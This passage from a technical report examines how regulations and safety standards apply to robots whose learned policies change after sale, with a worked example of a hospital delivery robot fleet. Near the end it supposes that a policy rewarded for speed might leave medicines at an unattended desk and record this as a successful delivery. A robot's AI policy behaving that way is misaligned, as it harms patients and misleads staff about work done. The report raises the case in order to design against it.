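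The unit has to protect workers without relying on the policy. If the force limit is 60 newtons, which could injure a trapped finger, and the risk assessment assumes that the policy will normally press with only 20, the worker's safety depends partly on the policy. The manufacturer would then have to lower the limit or treat the policy as part of the safety system.

The result would also change if engineers removed the unit and let the policy control how hard the arm presses when a hand is near. The policy would then perform a safety function while it was learning, and the manufacturer would need a notified body. If the engineers froze the policy before selling the arm, whether the manufacturer needed one would depend on the meaning of the disputed term.

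### ISO 10218 for industrial robots

The Regulation sets goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. Manufacturers can choose other methods, but if they follow a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has been reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the new law. It plans to add restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A manufacturer could then use such a standard to support claims about guards and emergency stops, but not about learning.

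ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece. The 2025 edition made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, and added cybersecurity requirements. None of these main changes provides a method for assessing a policy that retrains.

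The standard's approach suits fixed safety devices. Many robot safety functions have to reach *performance level d*, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this for the force-limiting unit from the failure rates of its parts and how its duplicate channels check each other. A learned policy has no comparable table of failure rates. By the 3/n rule, supporting the same figure through testing would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure or a change to the policy.

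### The draft for balancing robots

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the project began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Agility presented Digit 5 for work near people almost two years before that date.

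The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes, exoskeletons, robots that a person steers continuously, or hazards from extreme conditions such as work in freezers. Part 2 will deal with installing the robots in a particular workplace.

ISO's summary of the draft does not mention learning. Active balance and learning are separate issues, since a humanoid can balance with frozen weights and a wheeled robot can retrain without any risk of toppling. The two issues combine when a robot retrains the policy that keeps it upright. An update could then make the fallback unsafe, because the fallback also depends on balance.

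Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. This allows new methods, but a requirement such as "the robot must not fall on a person" is only useful if the standard also specifies how to test compliance and when to repeat the test after an update.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. For normal operation, the Regulation allows a stop that leaves the motors powered if the control system monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid could therefore sit down or hold its balance instead of going limp, but the manufacturer would have to show that this works from any posture the learned policy might reach.

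### The revision for care robots

ISO 13482 covers robots that help people directly. The 2014 edition applies to mobile servant robots, devices that physically assist the body and robots that carry people. The revision widens the scope to service robots in general. The standard excludes medical devices, so the powered knees come under different rules.

The 2014 edition already treats wrong decisions by an autonomous robot as a hazard that the manufacturer has to reduce. This requirement is useful for learning robots because it covers harm that occurs even though no part has broken, such as when a home robot steps back into someone.

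Decisions that change over time are harder to test before sale. A manufacturer could test how a robot hands over a cup and find the movement safe. Six months later, the robot might have learned to move faster because its user usually reaches out early, and the user's reactions might have slowed.

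## How changes after sale can be approved

A home robot that learns to hand over cups faster may no longer behave as it did in its tests. To approve such a robot, an assessor needs reasons to believe that later changes will be safe too. Engineers usually set out these reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

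A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. One claim might be that a delivery robot will stop before it touches anyone, and the evidence might be 300 stopping tests without a contact. The argument is the reason the tests support the claim, perhaps that they used the heaviest load and the most slippery floor in the building. If the owner later lays a more slippery floor, the test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. Retraining the robot's policy can also mean that the earlier tests no longer support the claim.

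Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined a safety case for systems that keep learning. They divide the main claim into four smaller ones:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- It can change its behaviour in response to what it learns without creating a new hazard.
- If it cannot do so, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- It is safe once it is in that state.

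Only a machine that changes needs the second claim, which is the hardest to support for on-robot learning. The claim would not have held for Domberg and Schildbach's model car, which kept driving and sliding while it retrained. Bragg and Habli focus on the structure of the argument and leave others to supply the evidence.

They also ask what "acceptably" should mean. Not every wrong decision is dangerous, and people often make poor safety decisions themselves, so a learning system might reduce the overall risk even if it makes mistakes. But whoever sets the threshold has to consider who benefits and who bears the risk. In a hospital, faster deliveries mainly help the staff, while a frail patient in the corridor is more likely to be hurt by a collision.

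Bragg and Habli leave open how tightly engineers should constrain learning. Loose limits may allow harm, but tight ones may prevent the system from discovering the safest action. They suggest letting the system make mistakes in simulation, although the simulation may differ from the real world. They also consider whether a system could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious". One problem is that a faulty sensor could introduce errors into the policy and the safety case at the same time.

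### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for building safety cases for machine-learning components, mainly those that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. They demonstrate the new version, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle has to avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight zones that could damage its load. The method has six stages:

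1. Engineers set safety requirements for the learned component. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in the harmful zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. They translate these requirements into a form that developers can use. Here they need no translation, because the policy controls the whole vehicle.
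3. They write plans for training, internal tests and verification. The original AMLAS produces datasets at this stage. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. The developers design the reward, train the policy and run their own tests.
5. The separate team tests the policy, including in situations likely to cause trouble.
6. Engineers install the policy in the complete system, try it in realistic scenarios and log the sequences of events that lead to errors.

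Each stage adds an argument and evidence to the safety case. If the policy fails a requirement, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in harmful zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Separate team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Separate team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

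The vehicle passed the developers' tests, but in targeted trials it missed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage. The separate team also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials. This model met all the requirements, so without the targeted trials the team would have approved the policy.

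The example has two weaknesses that an assessor should notice. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The time limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the reported time is an average, which can hide missions with much longer stays.

The published formulas for the probability model also swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the goal. As printed, the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The swap is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes corrected, but an assessor of a real safety case would have to catch it.

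Imrie and colleagues allow for extra training on the physical machine after simulation, but AMLAS-RL has no stage for learning in service. It could still handle fleet learning, because engineers can put each new version through training and verification again. A policy with fixed weights and a memory could go through the stages once if the verification plan varies what the policy has experienced before each test. The paper's example does not demonstrate this, because the vehicle's policy responds only to current sensor readings.

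The method suits on-robot learning poorly because its fifth stage needs a finished policy. Engineers could instead treat the learning software, its limits and its starting weights as the component, and verify complete adaptations. They would then make a claim about how the robot changes, as Bragg and Habli's second claim requires.

### Approval of new versions on the road

Carmakers in many countries already need approval for some software updates. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing updates. Before each release, the manufacturer checks whether the update affects an approved function, such as automated steering. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

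If a wireless update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state. This does not protect against an update that installs correctly but causes unsafe driving, such as the Waymo update that led vehicles to drive past stopped school buses.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes these rules, and its working group on automated vehicles has discussed learning for several years. In 2022 the expert from the carmakers' association OICA supported the view that new versions of AI software need approval under Regulation 156 before deployment if they are relevant to a vehicle's approval, according to the session report in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

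In May 2023 an expert from the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, went further and advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. According to the session report, France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The industry could easily accept this, since CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) described a practice of testing, freezing and then deploying software.

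A ban on online learning would stop on-robot learning, but it would still allow fleet learning if engineers tested and froze each version before release. Its effect on fixed-weight adaptation would depend on whether the rule referred to changes in weights or in behaviour.

The forum adopted a less absolute recommendation in June 2024. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification. The word "significantly" leaves room for small changes, which can add up. If each update may raise a model weight by 5%, 20 updates in a row can make it 2.65 times as large.

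### The draft regulation for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 the forum backed two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. One of them, a global technical regulation, was established on 24 June, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It does not apply automatically in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says countries should start bringing all or part of it into their own law, but can give notice that they are unable to.

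The other, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for the approval of vehicles and is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice for it on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the new rules were expected to take effect about a month after it was published.

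Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human driver. It needs an audited *safety management system*, the company's organisation and procedures for controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case, show that its tests and simulations are credible, and keep monitoring vehicles on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences.

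A co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits software that changes, because a manufacturer can use reports from the road to revise a safety case, but it also leaves more to the assessor's judgement. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that No. 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

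The next phase of the rules will have to cover learning more directly. The working group's list of tasks includes "system updates and thresholds" and "software parameter adaptation", which could cover learning on board the vehicle. It also includes systems in which one AI model does the entire driving task. The list suggests the first edition does not settle how much a driving system may change before it needs approval again. Draft amendments are due by January 2029.

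Guidance on the first edition could be adopted in March 2027. A draft from May 2026 explains safety cases and includes templates for reporting incidents, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft lists no separate topic on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate UN group on AI noted in April that current rules may need to be evaluated for AI-specific testing and updating. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) gives June 2027 as the deadline for that group's reference document.

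Governments and companies disagree less about AI that engineers retrain before release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan collected their views and found broad agreement that No. 185 generally works for single-model driving systems and that these systems should not be treated as a special case.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, partly so that they would not need new approval for every model update. This would make frequent updates practical, but an audit of a company's procedures does not show that a particular update is safe, so regulators would need strong evidence from vehicles in service.

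Such evidence can come from *leading indicators*, warning signs that appear before harm occurs, which Bragg and Habli recommend. The European Commission presented tests of two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the better measure for distinguishing crashes from normal driving. Its score of 0.883 means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator could watch for a shift in such a measure after an update, though a measure that works for car crashes may miss other dangers.

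### Plans for changes to medical devices

American law normally requires a manufacturer to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

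The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

1. **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists specific planned modifications. It also states whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site or patient.
2. **A modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance.
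3. **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device before and after each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and considers how several changes might affect one another.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. Any other significant change needs a new application.

The guidance therefore allows automatic changes that differ between devices, which is close to on-robot learning, but the changes must be specific enough to test. "The device will improve with experience" would be too vague. The four settings of the commercial powered knee would be easier to describe, but the protocol would also have to test combinations of settings and the transitions between them.

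A plan of this kind gives an assessor more to examine than the Dutch proposal does, because it names the changes and the tests. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what it wants to change, which is easier for predictable problems such as a worn wheel than for unforeseen ones.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital has 20 wheeled robots that carry medicines, meals and linen at up to 0.8 metres per second. A learned policy chooses each robot's path and speed. A separate safety unit, with fixed software and its own laser scanner, can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy does. The limits below are also invented. Neither set of rules would normally apply to these robots, because they are not road vehicles and carrying linen is not a medical function, but both offer a way to sort the changes.

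The safety unit limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second when anyone is within 2.5 metres, and stops it when anyone is within 0.8 metres. On every floor in the hospital, the robot can brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. If a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by about 1.2 metres while the robot slows to the lower speed, which leaves 1.3 metres. When the gap reaches 0.8 metres, the robot begins to stop, and the gap shrinks by another 0.6 metres before it is still. The robot therefore stops before the person reaches it, with about 0.2 metres to spare for delays in the sensors.

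| Change | Vehicle approach | Medical-device approach | Monitoring | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's memory adjusts to a heavy load, with fixed weights | Part of the original approval | Part of the original approval | Unusual braking or steering | Clear the memory while the robot is standing still |
| Eight steering weights adjust to a worn wheel on one robot | Approval first, if the change affects an approved function | Allowed in advance, within tested limits | Each new set of weights, path errors, safety stops | Restore the released weights and slow down |
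| Engineers retrain the driving policy for all 20 robots | Approval before release, if the change affects an approved function | Release after the tests in the plan | A small group of robots first, then the fleet | Return every robot to the previous version |
| Engineers add a learned person detector to the safety unit, or the robot starts carrying patients | Fresh approval | Fresh approval | Set out in the new safety case | Return to the old unit or the old use |

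The eight steering weights are the only ones that change without a separate test of each new version. The plan could allow each weight to move by up to 5% from its released value. Measuring from the released value prevents small changes from adding up. Testing every combination of highest and lowest values would take 2⁸ = 256 runs, or about 43 hours at ten minutes each. These runs would not prove that every combination in between is safe, because a neural network can respond unevenly. The safety unit is therefore still needed, and the testers should also run complete adaptations with a worn wheel.

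If the safety unit stopped a robot unusually often, the software would restore the released weights automatically. The wheel would still be worn, so the robot should also slow down and call a technician.

A newly trained driving policy needs more checking because any of its weights may have changed. Engineers would freeze it, run the regression tests and try it on a few robots first. Suppose the safety unit stops a robot about twice in every 100 hours under the old policy, and each robot works 12 hours a day. Two robots would make about five such stops in ten days. If the hospital withdrew the update after nine or more stops, it would catch a doubled rate only about 62% of the time. With four robots over the same ten days and a threshold of 15 stops, it would catch a doubled rate about 86% of the time. Under either rule, the hospital would withdraw an update that left the rate unchanged about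 6% of the time.

Counting safety stops would miss other kinds of harm. If the reward favoured fast deliveries, the policy might learn to leave medicines at an unattended desk. The robot could also block a corridor when a resuscitation team needs to pass, and a safety stop would make this worse. The plan would have to name these hazards, require a signature for medicines, and let staff push the robot aside. Reports from nurses would matter as much as the robot's data, because the robot may record a misplaced medicine as a successful delivery.

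Some changes in how a robot is used need fresh approval even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, if a hospital starts using a robot on a ward for people with dementia, patients might lean on it or follow it, and the hospital would then be using it outside the operating conditions covered by its safety case.

### Whether approval makes mid-task learning impossible

If every change to a robot's weights needed separate approval, the robot could not learn during a task. Suppose a hospital robot updates its steering every ten minutes, and a full test takes 300 ten-minute deliveries, or 50 hours. By the time testers had finished with one version, the robot would have updated its steering 300 times. If a wheel were worn, waiting for approval would also leave the robot steering poorly, which could create a risk.

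Defenders of mid-task learning can reply that the authority could approve fixed operating limits, the safety unit and the software that restricts learning, rather than each set of weights. The Machinery Regulation already takes a similar approach by banning changes that could create danger, even while a machine is learning.

The reply is convincing for collisions in the hospital corridor, because the robot is slow, it can stop almost anywhere, and its stopping distance is calculated the same way for every policy. But the approval holds only where the robot can brake as assumed, so the hospital would have to keep it off wet floors or set lower speeds for the whole building.

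An envelope can also prevent a robot from learning useful behaviour, as Bragg and Habli foresaw. If the envelope kept the robot out of patients' rooms, the robot could never learn to pull into an empty room to clear the corridor for an emergency team. Engineers could test this manoeuvre separately and then ask the authority to extend the envelope.

The argument for relying on a safety envelope is much weaker where the learned policy itself provides the protection. Limiting the speed and force of a robot that lifts patients would not ensure that it supports the person's head or keeps its balance. An envelope wide enough for normal freeway driving also allows many dangerous movements. In both cases, an assessor would still need evidence about what the policy will do after it changes, which the envelope was supposed to make unnecessary.

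Such robots can still learn between tasks. The lifting robot could record how a patient moves, and engineers could retrain the policy elsewhere and test it with a weighted dummy. The patient would have to wait for the improvement, but the policy would not change while the robot was holding them.
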